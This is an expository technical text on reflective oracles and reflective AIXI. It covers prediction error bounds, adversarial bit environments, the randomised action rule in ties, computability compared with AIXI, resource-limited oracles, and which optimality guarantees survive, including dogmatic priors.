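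We can avoid the most exotic classes by choosing a limit-computable oracle. Wyeth and colleagues showed that every environment in the class then has limit-computable next-percept probabilities. The mixture is itself in the class, so its forecasts are also limit computable, like those of ordinary Solomonoff induction. Many such oracles exist, and nobody has singled out one as the natural choice. Wyeth and colleagues also leave open whether any noncomputable measure belongs to the class under every reflective oracle.

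## How to check that the predictor learns, even when its environment consults it

Let μ be the environment in the reflective class that generates the data, and let w be its prior weight. The mixture ξ̄ dominates μ, meaning that ξ̄(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every string x. This inequality bounds the predictor's total error over an infinite sequence. It holds for every μ in the class, even one that queries the oracle about the predictor and whose output depends on the answer.

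### The error bound

μ and ξ̄ each assign a probability to the first n bits, x. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/ξ̄(x)) is at most ln(1/w) for every x, so its average over data from μ is also at most ln(1/w), however large n is.

Both μ(x) and ξ̄(x) are products of next-bit probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per bit. Let p be μ's probability that the next bit is 1, and let q be the predictor's. Given the bits so far, the expected value of the next term is

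d(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the *relative entropy* or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast q is from the truth p. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that d(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². For p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, for example, d is about 0.082 and 2(p − q)² is 0.08. Since the expected terms add up to at most ln(1/w), the squared errors satisfy

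expected total of (p − q)² over all bits ≤ ½ · ln(1/w).

If the true hypothesis has a 20-bit code and the weights are 2^-length, then ln(1/w) is 20 · 0.693, or about 13.9. The total expected squared error is at most half that, about 6.9, no matter how long the data run. So on average, the predictor is off by 0.1 or more on at most 693 bits, because each such bit adds at least 0.01 to the total.

A finite expected total means that the actual total is finite with μ-probability one, so the errors tend to zero. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) derives convergence from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires only that the mixture give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. He also proves a bound on log loss, which is −log of the probability a forecast gave to the bit that occurred. On every finite string, not just on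 average, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most log(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's weight. For a 20-bit hypothesis this is 20 bits. The bound holds even if no hypothesis in the class is true.

Neither bound determines when the errors occur. A finite total allows isolated large errors late in the stream, although Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, concludes that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits seen. His conclusion is right for errors that shrink steadily. He also discusses a case of late errors in a related question-answering system, which has learned to answer algebra questions and suddenly receives linguistics questions. A source that can answer both kinds has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions. It therefore has a smaller weight and a larger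 error bound, which allows for the errors after the switch.

### Which steps depend on completion

Most of the argument is the same as in Solomonoff's theorem for ordinary induction. Solomonoff states the same bound, half the logarithm of the dominance constant, and then extends it to any two normalised probability measures where one dominates the other. This extension assumes nothing about computability, so it applies directly to ξ̄ and μ. The proof takes logarithms, splits the sum and applies Pinsker's inequality, and none of these steps involves an oracle.

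Completion matters because the formula for d(p, q) uses 1 − q as the predictor's probability of a 0. This fails for semimeasures, because some of the probability belongs to programs that have stopped printing. Solomonoff solves this by normalising, or dividing the two next-bit probabilities by their sum. If the raw probabilities of 1 and 0 are 0.36 and 0.44, as in the earlier example of completion, the normalised ones are 0.45 and 0.55, and their ratio is unchanged. Wyeth and colleagues note that completion resembles normalisation but may not preserve the ratio. Neither method lowers the probability of any string, so both preserve dominance. According to Solomonoff, Peter Gács showed that the theorem also holds for the unnormalised predictor, but with a much larger constant.

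Completion also extends the theorem to more data sources. In ordinary induction, the theorem covers data from any computable probability measure, which excludes the predictor itself. In the reflective class, every member is a probability measure, so any of them can be the true distribution μ, including the predictor ξ̄. If a copy of the predictor generates the data, the error is zero from the first bit.

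### Why ordinary Solomonoff induction has no adversarial hypothesis

An environment could try to defeat the predictor by always producing the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg's version applies to any computable predictor. At each step, a program computes the predictor's forecast and outputs a bit to which the predictor gave probability at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, and some hypothesis predicts it perfectly. But the predictor gives the first n bits of the sequence a probability of at most 2^-n, so the predictor's log loss grows by at least one bit per step. Therefore, no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence.

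No program can compute Solomonoff induction's forecasts, so no program can print the sequence that opposes them, in which every bit is one the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. Dominance also shows this. If a program of weight 2^-20 printed the sequence, the predictor would have to give every prefix of it a probability of at least 2^-20. But the predictor gives the first 21 bits a probability of at most 2^-21, which is a contradiction.

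The usual class of hypotheses does contain the ordinary mixture in a weak sense. Leonid Levin's formal version of Solomonoff's theory uses all *lower semicomputable* semimeasures, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Sterkenburg compares this choice to one in the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list all computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, ... that give an answer on every input. Then g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would be such a function but would differ from every function on the list. If the list also includes programs that may run forever, g can be on it, because g can be undefined at its own position. Similarly, the mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures is itself lower semicomputable, so it appears in its own sum.

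Ordinary Solomonoff induction makes uncomputable forecasts, so its hypotheses do not include a world that reads the forecast and does the opposite. Allowing undefined values avoids the contradiction such a world would create, but leaves these worlds out. Reflective induction allows random answers instead and can include them.

### The adversarial bit environment

Let P be the predictor's machine. On input x, the environment E queries the oracle on (P, x, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues used this example in the 2015 talk and remarked that one could do the same to a real-world predictor. E never runs P, so the two machines do not simulate each other forever. E always halts and uses the same oracle as P, so it belongs to the reflective class with positive weight, and the error bound applies to it. According to the talk, the predictor converges to perfect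 predictions in this environment, which means predicting that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.5.

The following numbers are an invented illustration and do not come from the talk. Suppose that E is the true environment and starts with weight 0.2. All other hypotheses together have weight 0.8 and always give the bit 1 a combined probability of 0.7. The weights add up to 1, so P always halts and the oracle's answers about it are accurate. If E outputs 1 with probability e, the predictor's forecast is

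f = 0.2 · e + 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56 + 0.2 · e.

The forecast is above 0.5 whatever e is, so the oracle returns 1 and E outputs 0 for certain. This gives e = 0 and f = 0.56. The predictor gave the bit 0 a probability of 0.44, and E gave it a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, the weight of E rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.44, or about 0.45.

With the new weight, the forecast is f = 0.38 + 0.45 · e. If E were certain to output 0, f would be about 0.38, the oracle would return 0, and E would have to output 1. If E were certain to output 1, f would be about 0.84, the oracle would return 1, and E would have to output 0. The only consistent forecast is 0.5, where the oracle may answer at random. For f to equal 0.5, e must be 0.26, so the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.74.

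The next bit can raise or lower the weight of E:

| Situation | Weight of E | Forecast for 1 | E's true probability of 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.314 |
| Second bit | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.058 |
| Third bit, if the second was 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
| Third bit, if the second was 1 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.286 |
| Later, at weight 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.000004 |

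The second bit is 1 with probability 0.26, and if it is, the predictor loses most of what it had learned. The expected squared error over the first three bits is about 0.45. The total over the infinite stream is at most ½ · ln 5, or about 0.80, so all later bits can add at most about 0.35.

This bound also implies that the weight of E approaches 1. The gap between the forecast and E's true probability of a 1 is f − e = (1 − w) · (0.7 − e), where w is now the current weight of E. In this example e never exceeds 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.2 · (1 − w). The squared gaps have a finite sum, so 1 − w tends to zero. The forecast and e then both tend to 0.5.

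The value 0.7 is not essential. Once E has more than half of the weight, it cannot consistently output either bit for certain, whatever the other hypotheses predict. If E output 0 for certain, the forecast would be below 0.5, and if it output 1 for certain, the forecast would be above 0.5. So the forecast must be exactly 0.5, and E's probability of outputting 1 lies between 1 − 0.5/w and 0.5/w, where w is E's weight. Both bounds tend to 0.5 as w tends to 1.

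Putnam's argument fails here because it requires a definite bit at every step, but the oracle may answer at random at the threshold. The predictor still learns if E queries about 0.6 instead of 0.5, because the forecast and the true probability then both tend to 0.6.

The predictor still guesses the next bit correctly only about half the time in the long run. It has learned E's probabilities, and E now behaves almost exactly like a fair coin, so no other member of the class can do much better. Putnam's sequence is worse for a computable predictor, because a simple program would have predicted every bit of it.

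An environment can instead conform to the forecast by outputting the oracle's answer on (P, x, 1/2) without flipping it. Suppose this environment has weight 0.6 and the other hypotheses again give the bit 1 probability 0.7. If it outputs 1 for certain, the forecast is 0.88, and if it outputs 0 for certain, the forecast is 0.28. Both cases are consistent, as is a mixed answer that puts the forecast at exactly 0.5. The chosen oracle determines which of the three happens. The error bound holds in all of them and gives no reason to expect one over another.

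### Environments that the guarantee does not cover

The error bound covers only environments that a machine can sample using the same oracle as the predictor. Computable environments always qualify, whichever reflective oracle we choose. For a computable probability measure ν, Wyeth and colleagues use a machine that outputs each symbol a after the string x with probability ν(xa)/ν(x). If ν(x) is zero, the machine may loop, and the oracle then assigns the missing probability arbitrarily. The assignment doesn't matter because every continuation of x has probability zero.

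An environment with a stronger oracle can still defeat the reflective predictor. If the oracle O is limit computable, so are the predictor's forecasts, and a machine with a halting oracle can compute them to within 0.05. Suppose this machine outputs 0 when its estimate of the forecast for 1 is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The predictor then never gives the bit that occurs a probability above 0.55, even though the sequence is deterministic, so the predictor's class of environments does not contain this sequence. A halting oracle is also enough to defeat ordinary Solomonoff induction.

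Sterkenburg describes Putnam's argument as a conflict between the demands that a universal method detect every computable pattern and that it be computable itself. The reflective predictor meets both demands if "computable" means computable with the reflective oracle O. It is not computable in the ordinary sense, because no program can compute an exact reflective oracle. Putnam's theorem still holds for every predictor that someone could run.

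Even inside the class, convergence holds with probability one, but not on every sequence. If a fair coin lands heads forever, the predictor will come to expect heads, although the true probability is still 0.5. Sterkenburg cites a related result that for any two ordinary universal predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. The log-loss bound still holds on such sequences.

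The error bound also covers only the bits that arrive. An agent's observations depend on its actions, and good predictions along its own path do not guarantee good actions.

### Comparison with the ordinary Solomonoff class

Without an oracle, next-bit machines yield only the semimeasures whose *conditional* probabilities (of the next symbol given the past) a program can approximate from below. Leike and colleagues note that this class is strictly smaller than Levin's. It lacks, for example, Solomonoff's distribution M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that no program can approximate M's conditional probabilities from below.

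An approximation from below may never drop, but an estimate based on the programs found so far can. Suppose those that print x have a total weight of 0.02, and half of this weight belongs to programs that continue with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 0.5. If we later find another program, with weight 0.005, that prints x and continues with a 0, the estimate drops to 0.4. By the theorem, no other method can approximate these probabilities from below either.

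Wyeth and colleagues prove that, without an oracle, a probabilistic machine can sample a semimeasure if and only if a program can approximate the semimeasure's conditional probabilities from below. To approximate a machine's probabilities, the program searches through the possible sequences of coin flips. It adds 2^-l to the lower bound for output a for each sequence of length l after which the machine halts with output a. Conversely, to sample from probabilities that a program can approximate from below, a machine marks off intervals in the same way the reflective predictor does to sample its next bit.

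With a reflective oracle, the interval method still works, but Wyeth and colleagues consider it unclear whether the search does. Each result of a coin flip has a known probability of 1/2, but an oracle call at the borderline returns 1 with a probability that the searching program is not given. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use the term *O-sampled* for the semimeasures that Leike and colleagues had called "lower semicomputable with oracle access".

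It seems possible to remove this doubt, although Wyeth and colleagues do not claim to do so. Let Tₖ be the machine that runs T for k steps and outputs 1 if T has returned the symbol a by then, and 0 otherwise. Tₖ always halts, so the oracle's answers about it are accurate, and a binary search can estimate the probability that Tₖ outputs 1 to any precision. As k grows, these probabilities rise towards the probability that T returns a.

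The error bound does not depend on resolving this doubt, because it concerns completed hypotheses, which are probability measures. Wyeth and colleagues prove that an oracle machine can sample from a probability measure if and only if it can estimate the measure's conditional probabilities to any precision. Completed hypotheses have both properties, even under the looser 2016 definition of the oracle.

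The semimeasures that the smaller class lacks are all defective, meaning they give some probability to the data stopping, since every lower semicomputable probability measure is computable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so an upper bound on each one follows from lower bounds on the others. The convergence theorem assumes that a probability measure generates the data, so the smaller class still contains every member of the larger class that the theorem allows as the source.

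The difference could still matter for log loss. On every sequence, the ordinary mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any lower semicomputable semimeasure by at most a constant. Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues do not prove this for the reflective mixture under every reflective oracle, but it does hold under some. A reflective oracle can complete a looping machine to any probability measure, including the normalised version of M. Under an oracle that completes a looping machine to normalised M, the reflective mixture dominates normalised M, which dominates M and so every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

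## How to build reflective AIXI on this prior

Like AIXI, reflective AIXI chooses actions to maximize expected discounted reward, but it uses the reflective predictor for its forecasts. An oracle machine can carry out every step with the same oracle O that the environments use.

### Actions as an input

The environments in the reflective class take the actions as given and forecast only the percepts, which is why Leike and colleagues call the actions *contextual*. Let ν(e | ha) be the probability that the environment ν gives to the percept e after the history h and the action a. The posterior weight of ν has the same form as before, with every probability now conditional on the actions:

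w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(percepts in h | actions in h) / ξ̄(percepts in h | actions in h).

Suppose there are two environments with weight 1/2 each. One gives reward 1 with probability 0.8 after action α and 0.4 after action β, and the other has these probabilities swapped. If the agent takes α, the weights stay at 1/2, because neither environment assigns a probability to the action. If a reward of 1 follows, the weight of the environment where α is better rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. The agent therefore learns from the results of its actions, but its choice of action is not evidence about the world.

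The earlier proofs still work with actions as context. The mixture ξ̄ dominates every environment in the class for every sequence of actions, and ξ̄ is itself in the class. We can therefore treat ξ̄ as a single environment and ask which actions are best in it. Its forecasts for later cycles use weights updated on the percepts between now and then, so an agent that plans in ξ̄ takes into account what it would learn.

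### Discounted value

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite. A discount function gives the reward in cycle t a nonnegative weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. Γₜ is the sum of the weights from cycle t onwards. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history.

The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted reward from now on, divided by Γₜ so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Taking action a after history h in cycle t has the value

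V(ha) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ ν(e | ha) · (γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(hae)),

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, and r is the reward in e. The value V(h) before the choice of action is the average of V(ha) over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For the *optimal value* V\*, we replace this average with the maximum over the actions. A policy is optimal in ν if it attains the optimal value after every history.

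With the discount γₜ = 0.9^t, the value of an action is 0.1 times the expected next reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the best continuation. Suppose α pays reward 1 with probability 0.8, β pays it with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has expected value 0.6 after either action. Then V\*(hα) = 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62 and V\*(hβ) = 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58.

The construction requires a program that can compute both γₜ and Γₜ to any precision. Wyeth and colleagues point out that computing the individual weights γₜ is not enough, because it only lets us approximate their sum from below. However many weights we add up, we can't know whether a large one comes later.

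### Computing the optimal value with the oracle

The optimal value depends on infinitely many future cycles, but an oracle machine can compute it to any precision in two steps:

1. Plan d cycles ahead and count all later rewards as zero. The machine goes through every possible sequence of d actions and percepts, averages over percepts, and takes the maximum over actions, starting from the last cycle and working back. This procedure is called *expectimax*. The oracle supplies the probabilities ν(e | ha) to any precision, by the binary search that completes a machine.
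2. Bound the error. Leaving out the later rewards can only lower the result, and it can lower it by at most Γₜ₊d/Γₜ, the share of the discount weight that lies beyond the plan. The true value lies between the result and the result plus this share.

The share tends to zero as d grows, so the machine can meet any error target by planning far enough ahead. With the discount above, the share is 0.9^d, which falls below 0.01 at d = 44. With two actions and two percepts, a plan of 44 cycles covers 4⁴⁴ sequences, or about 3 · 10²⁶, and the theory does not account for the computation this takes.

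Leike and colleagues adapted this argument from Leike and Hutter, who had used it for an agent that knows its environment, a computable probability measure. The argument fails for AIXI without a reflective oracle because the mixture's forecasts are then only limit computable, so a planner cannot determine how accurate they are, however far ahead it plans.

Completion also settles how to value environments that can end. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, which can stop producing percepts, and theorists have defined value for them in two ways. The original definition counts only rewards on histories that continue forever, so it "conditions on surviving forever", as Leike and Hutter put it. In their example, action α gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while action β gives a tiny reward ε and the environment continues with zero reward. Under the original definition, α is worth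 nothing and the agent takes β. The recursive definition, which the formula for V(ha) uses, counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent takes α.

The two definitions agree for probability measures, and every environment in the reflective class is a probability measure, so reflective AIXI has no hypothesis on which its percepts cease. If we write Leike and Hutter's example as an oracle machine that loops after α, the oracle completes it with some stream of percepts, and the rewards in that stream depend on the oracle. With the discount of 0.9, the value of α is at least 0.1 for any completion and the value of β is 0.1 · ε, so the agent takes α. The completion can change the decision in closer cases. If β gave a reward of 0.9 once and then 0.3 in every later cycle, its value would be 0.36, and the value of α would be anything from 0.1 to 1, depending on the rewards in the completion.

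### The action rule

We can now compute the values of α and β to any precision, but Wyeth and colleagues explain that an agent that keeps computing until it knows which is larger may never act. If the values differ by 0.04, as in the example, a plan of 38 cycles is always enough to show which is larger. If they differ by a billionth, a longer plan will show it. But if they are equal, no estimate can rule out a tiny difference in either direction, so the agent calculates forever. The agent could stop at a fixed precision and accept a small loss, but its policy would then be only approximately optimal.

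Fallenstein and colleagues had stated in 2015 that the oracle removes this difficulty, and Leike and colleagues supplied the proof in 2016. The proof uses a machine T that outputs 1 on the history h with probability

T(1 | h) = (V\*(hα) − V\*(hβ) + 1) / 2,

and outputs 0 otherwise. Since both values lie between 0 and 1, this is always a valid probability. It is above 1/2 if α is better, below 1/2 if β is better, and exactly 1/2 if they are equal.

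T can only estimate the values, but it can still output 1 with exactly this probability. It compares a random number with increasingly accurate estimates, much as the reflective predictor does to sample its next bit, and it halts with probability one.

The agent queries the oracle on (T, h, 1/2), instead of running T, to ask whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It takes α if the oracle returns 1 and β if it returns 0.

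| V\*(hα) | V\*(hβ) | T outputs 1 with probability | Oracle's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1, with certainty | α |
| 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0, with certainty | β |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 or 1, possibly at random | either |

In the first row, an agent that ran T and followed its output would take β 48% of the time. The oracle would return 1 every time, because a reflective oracle must return 1 with certainty whenever the probability of a 1 exceeds the threshold. If the values differed by only 10⁻¹², T would output 1 with probability 0.5000000000005, and the oracle would still always return 1. The rule is therefore exact for every gap, and the agent never has to decide how precise its estimates should be.

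When the values are equal, the oracle may return either bit with any probability, and either answer is correct because both actions are optimal. The agent therefore takes an optimal action in all three cases, and since this holds after every history, its policy is optimal. The agent needs only one answer from the oracle, which doesn't reveal whether a tie occurred.

### Why the policy has to be random in ties

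Every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, because we can break ties by taking the earliest action in an order chosen in advance. But to follow such a policy the agent must know when a tie occurs, and Leike and colleagues remark that deterministic optimal policies are typically not computable with the reflective oracle. There are exceptions. For example, if α is always better than β, the policy that always takes α is optimal and trivial to compute.

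For the mixture ξ̄, we can prove that no exception exists if infinitely many discount weights are positive. Leike and Hutter used an adversarial environment to prove that AIXI is not computable, and the same argument works here. Suppose that some oracle machine computes a deterministic policy π that is optimal in ξ̄. Let D be an environment that runs π alongside the agent. D gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows π, and reward 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onwards.

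D is an oracle machine, so it belongs to the class with some weight, say 2⁻²⁰. Let an agent follow π in D. It receives zero reward forever, and the mixture's predictions converge to this, so the value that ξ̄ assigns to following π tends to zero. The posterior weight of D never drops below 2⁻²⁰, because D gave probability 1 to everything that happened. Deviating has value 1 in D, so its value under the mixture is always at least 2⁻²⁰. Eventually this exceeds the value of following π, which contradicts the assumption that π is optimal.

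The action rule avoids the contradiction because it may randomise. We can let D run the rule itself, with its own calls to the oracle. If D's predictions matched the agent's actions forever and the rule never randomised, the argument above would apply again. So at some point along this path, the values of α and β must be exactly equal, and the rule must take each action with positive probability. The agent's oracle call and D's are independent, so they can then return different bits, in which case the rewards begin.

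Wyeth and colleagues use the same observation to resolve an apparent paradox in game theory. Purely rational players could converge to an equilibrium in which they randomise, even though a Bayes-optimal policy can always be made deterministic. In the reflective setting, the class of policies that the players consider contains the random policies but may not contain their deterministic versions.

### More than two actions

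The 2016 paper assumes two actions. Wyeth and colleagues extend the rule to any finite number of actions by comparing them in pairs, an idea they credit to the 2015 paper on reflective oracles and game theory. For each pair, they build a machine like T from the values of the two actions. The agent compares its current best action with the next untested one by calling the oracle once, and keeps the winner, so it makes three calls to choose among four actions.

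Suppose four actions have values 0.58, 0.62, 0.40 and 0.62. The agent uses the oracle to compare them in order. It replaces the first action with the second and then keeps the second over the third, both with certainty. The oracle may return either answer when the agent compares the second with the fourth, and both actions are optimal. No comparison can replace an action with a worse one, so the agent always ends with an action of maximum value. The order of comparisons can affect how often each tied action wins, but not the value the agent attains.

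### The agent's policy is computable with the oracle

The theorem on the action rule holds for every environment in the reflective class, including ξ̄. An oracle machine can therefore compute an optimal policy for ξ̄, and this policy is reflective AIXI. The result holds for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, such as 2^-K(T).

An environment can run the agent's policy as a subroutine because the policy is an oracle machine, though the policy is not itself an environment, since it takes histories and returns actions. The class therefore includes environments in which a copy of the agent trades with, predicts or competes with the agent, and every modification of those environments that an oracle machine can compute. The prior gives each of them positive weight, so the agent has a *grain of truth* when it faces one. Fallenstein and colleagues note that AIXI, by contrast,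 cannot accurately model a game against even one other AIXI.

Classes that contain their own optimal agents are hard to find. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose the class consists of policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player believes that the opponent uses one of these policies, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This response is also in the class, whatever the prior. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the Bayes-optimal response is no longer in the class. Adding that response enlarges the class, which can change the best response again.

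The reflective class avoids this regress because an oracle machine can compute the best response, and the class contains everything an oracle machine can compute.

### Comparison with the computability of AIXI

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because an ordinary program cannot approximate anything harder, which would make the ideal useless as a guide to practical research. They measure how far AIXI is from this standard by the level of halting oracle needed to compute it. A level-one oracle decides which ordinary programs halt, a level-two oracle decides which machines with a level-one oracle halt, and so on. A quantity is limit computable exactly when a machine with a level-one oracle can compute it.

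The table gives their results for an infinite horizon with discounting, next to those for reflective AIXI when O is a limit-computable reflective oracle.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows a computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with the original definition of value | a level-three oracle is enough; not limit computable for some universal machines | a level-two oracle is enough; not limit computable for some universal machines |
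| AIXI with the recursive definition of value | a level-two oracle is enough | limit computable |
| Reflective AIXI | limit computable, with random choices in ties | limit computable |

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's difficulty to two causes: the original definition conditions on surviving forever, which the recursive definition corrects, and actions can tie in value. They show that if the optimal value is at one level, an exactly optimal policy is at most one level higher, because testing whether two values are equal is harder than finding which of two unequal values is larger. In the table, the exact policy for each ordinary agent is one level above the approximate policy.

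Reflective AIXI does not need the extra level. Its probability of taking α is the oracle's answer on (T, h, 1/2), which an ordinary program can approximate in the limit. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the result as a stochastic anytime algorithm. The algorithm runs the search for the oracle for k steps, reads off the current estimate of the probability of α, and takes α with that probability. As k grows, the estimates converge to 1 if α is strictly better. In a tie, they converge to the oracle's probability without the program having to recognise the tie.

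Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to agents that are part of their own world, mainly for this reason. They describe it as a better computability result than anyone has demonstrated for AIXI, which leaves open whether AIXI is more computable than its known bounds show. Leike and Hutter's lower bound for the recursive definition of AIXI rules out only a computable policy, so it does not show that exact AIXI is harder than limit computable.

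The advantage is also smaller if approximate optimality is enough, because AIXI with the recursive definition then has a limit-computable version too. That version is still outside its own hypothesis class, which does not include programs that print their actions only in the limit. Reflection allows a single agent to be exactly optimal under its prior, limit computable, and inside its own hypothesis class.

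### A possible version with bounded resources

Limit computability does not bound the agent's computation time. Wyeth and Hutter call this unbounded computation the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one. An agent that already computes without limit has nothing to gain from a faster version of itself, and they consider it unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

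Hutter defined a computable counterpart to ordinary AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs of length at most l that take at most time t in each cycle. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* points out that a machine running AIXItl would be a physical object in the world it tries to learn about. Its hypotheses would still treat it as outside that world, so AIXItl, though bounded, has the same problem as AIXI.

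*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, proposes an oracle that could lead to a reflective counterpart. The oracle has to be accurate only about machines that run for a short time, and these machines may query the same oracle. The obvious definition includes a number n in each query and requires the oracle to be accurate about every machine whose running time is at most some polynomial in n.

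The post shows that this requirement is too strong. Suppose a machine simulates a long computation for n steps and, if the computation has not finished, queries the oracle about itself with an exponentially larger number in place of n. Writing this number down takes little time, so the machine stays within its time limit, yet each nested query allows exponentially more simulation. Through this chain of queries, the oracle would eventually reveal the output of any program that halts, which no computable oracle can do.

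The post therefore adds a rule that a machine may not give its own queries a higher limit than it received. If f(n) is the time limit for the original query, every query in the chain it starts must stay within f(n) in both running time and length. Only finitely many queries are that short, so the oracle needs consistent answers only for a finite set of machines that may query it about one another. If a machine breaks the rule, the oracle may return anything. According to the post, the resulting oracles are computable.

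They would also be powerful for their running time. A machine can simulate a few steps of a long computation, write the intermediate state into a query, and leave the next few steps to the machine that the query is about. A chain of short computations can therefore carry out a long one, provided that the long one needs little memory. A machine can also find out whether a problem has a solution by asking whether a random guess has any chance of solving it. Both abilities look useful for planning, since expectimax takes enormous time but needs little memory if it works through one branch at a time.

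The post says the oracle can "probably" yield a reflective version of AIXItl but does not construct one. It reports about two hours of work on the theorems. A commenter objected that the proof that such oracles exist did not seem rigorous, though they expected it could be repaired, and found the proof about chains of short computations unclear. Besides the oracle, a bounded agent would need a prior over short-running machines and a proof that it can compute the mixture and the action rule within the limit it sets for its hypotheses. Otherwise the agent would again be too powerful to appear in its own hypothesis class.

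## Which optimality guarantees of AIXI survive

An oracle machine can compute reflective AIXI, and the agent is in its own hypothesis class, but neither fact shows that the agent acts well in a world it does not know. Hutter and others proved that ordinary AIXI is Bayes-optimal, learns the value of its own behaviour, is Pareto optimal, and gets the highest score on a formal measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, argued that these results establish much less about how well AIXI acts than people had hoped. Most of their objections also apply to reflective AIXI, and the standard repair works for it too.

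### Bayes-optimality

Reflective AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction, since it maximises expected reward under its own mixture. This is a weak guarantee because it refers only to the agent's own beliefs. Suppose there are two possible environments. In one, taking α first leads to reward 1 forever (heaven) and taking β first leads to reward 0 forever (hell). In the other, the two actions are swapped. If the agent gives each environment weight 1/2, both actions have expected value 1/2, so either choice is Bayes-optimal. An agent that knew the environment would get 1 in either case, but any single policy gets less than that in at least one of them. No policy can therefore be optimal in every environment from the start.

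### On-policy convergence of value

The agent does learn how well its own behaviour pays. Let μ be an environment in the reflective class with positive prior weight, and let π be any policy. If π acts in μ and produces the history h, then with probability one

V(π, μ, h) − V(π, ξ̄, h) → 0 as h grows,

where V(π, μ, h) is the true value of continuing with π, and V(π, ξ̄, h) is the value that the mixture predicts. Leike and colleagues state this for the reflective class, and Leike gives a proof that covers any countable class:

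1. The mixture dominates μ. This still holds when we include the actions of π, since they add the same factor on both sides.
2. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the two distributions then *merge*. The largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event in the whole remaining future tends to zero.
3. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the two values can't differ by more than the two distributions do.

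Step 2 is stronger than the earlier bound on prediction errors, which concerns only the next percept. Small next-percept errors could add up over a long future, but merging rules this out, so the theorem does not require a limit on how far ahead the agent looks.

The theorem is *on-policy*, meaning that it compares two estimates of the same policy's value on histories which that policy produced. If a different policy would earn more in μ but the mixture predicts that it would earn less, the agent doesn't try it and never gets the evidence that could correct the prediction. The agent can therefore remain wrong about everything it does not do, even after its predictions about what it does become perfectly accurate.

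### An irreversible trap

The following numbers are an invented illustration. The agent can stay, which pays 0.3 in every cycle, or test another action, which changes the rewards permanently. Three hypotheses agree about staying and disagree about testing:

| Hypothesis: testing leads to | Ordinary prior | Dogmatic prior | Value of staying | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward 1 forever | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1 |
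| reward 0.2 forever | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| reward 0 forever | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

Under the ordinary prior, testing has expected value 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36. This is more than 0.3, so the agent tests. The dogmatic prior keeps a tenth of each ordinary weight and puts the rest on the trap. Testing then has expected value 0.036, so the agent stays.

It also stays in every later cycle, because all three hypotheses predict a reward of 0.3 for staying and so the posterior weights never change. If testing in fact leads to reward 1 forever, the agent loses 0.7 per cycle, even though its estimate of its own value is exactly right. A weight of just over 1/6 on the trap would have been enough to keep it from testing, because 5/6 of 0.36 is 0.3.

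The agent's reasoning is correct. If the trap is real, staying is the right choice, and the agent can only find out by risking falling into it. But only the prior supports a weight of 0.9 on the trap, and the agent will never collect the evidence that could change that weight.

### How the dogmatic prior works in general

Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior can do this for almost any behaviour. Given a computable deterministic policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, they define an environment that produces percepts as ξ does while the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. In the version in Leike's thesis, the new mixture puts weight 1 − ε on environments of this kind and ε on ξ.

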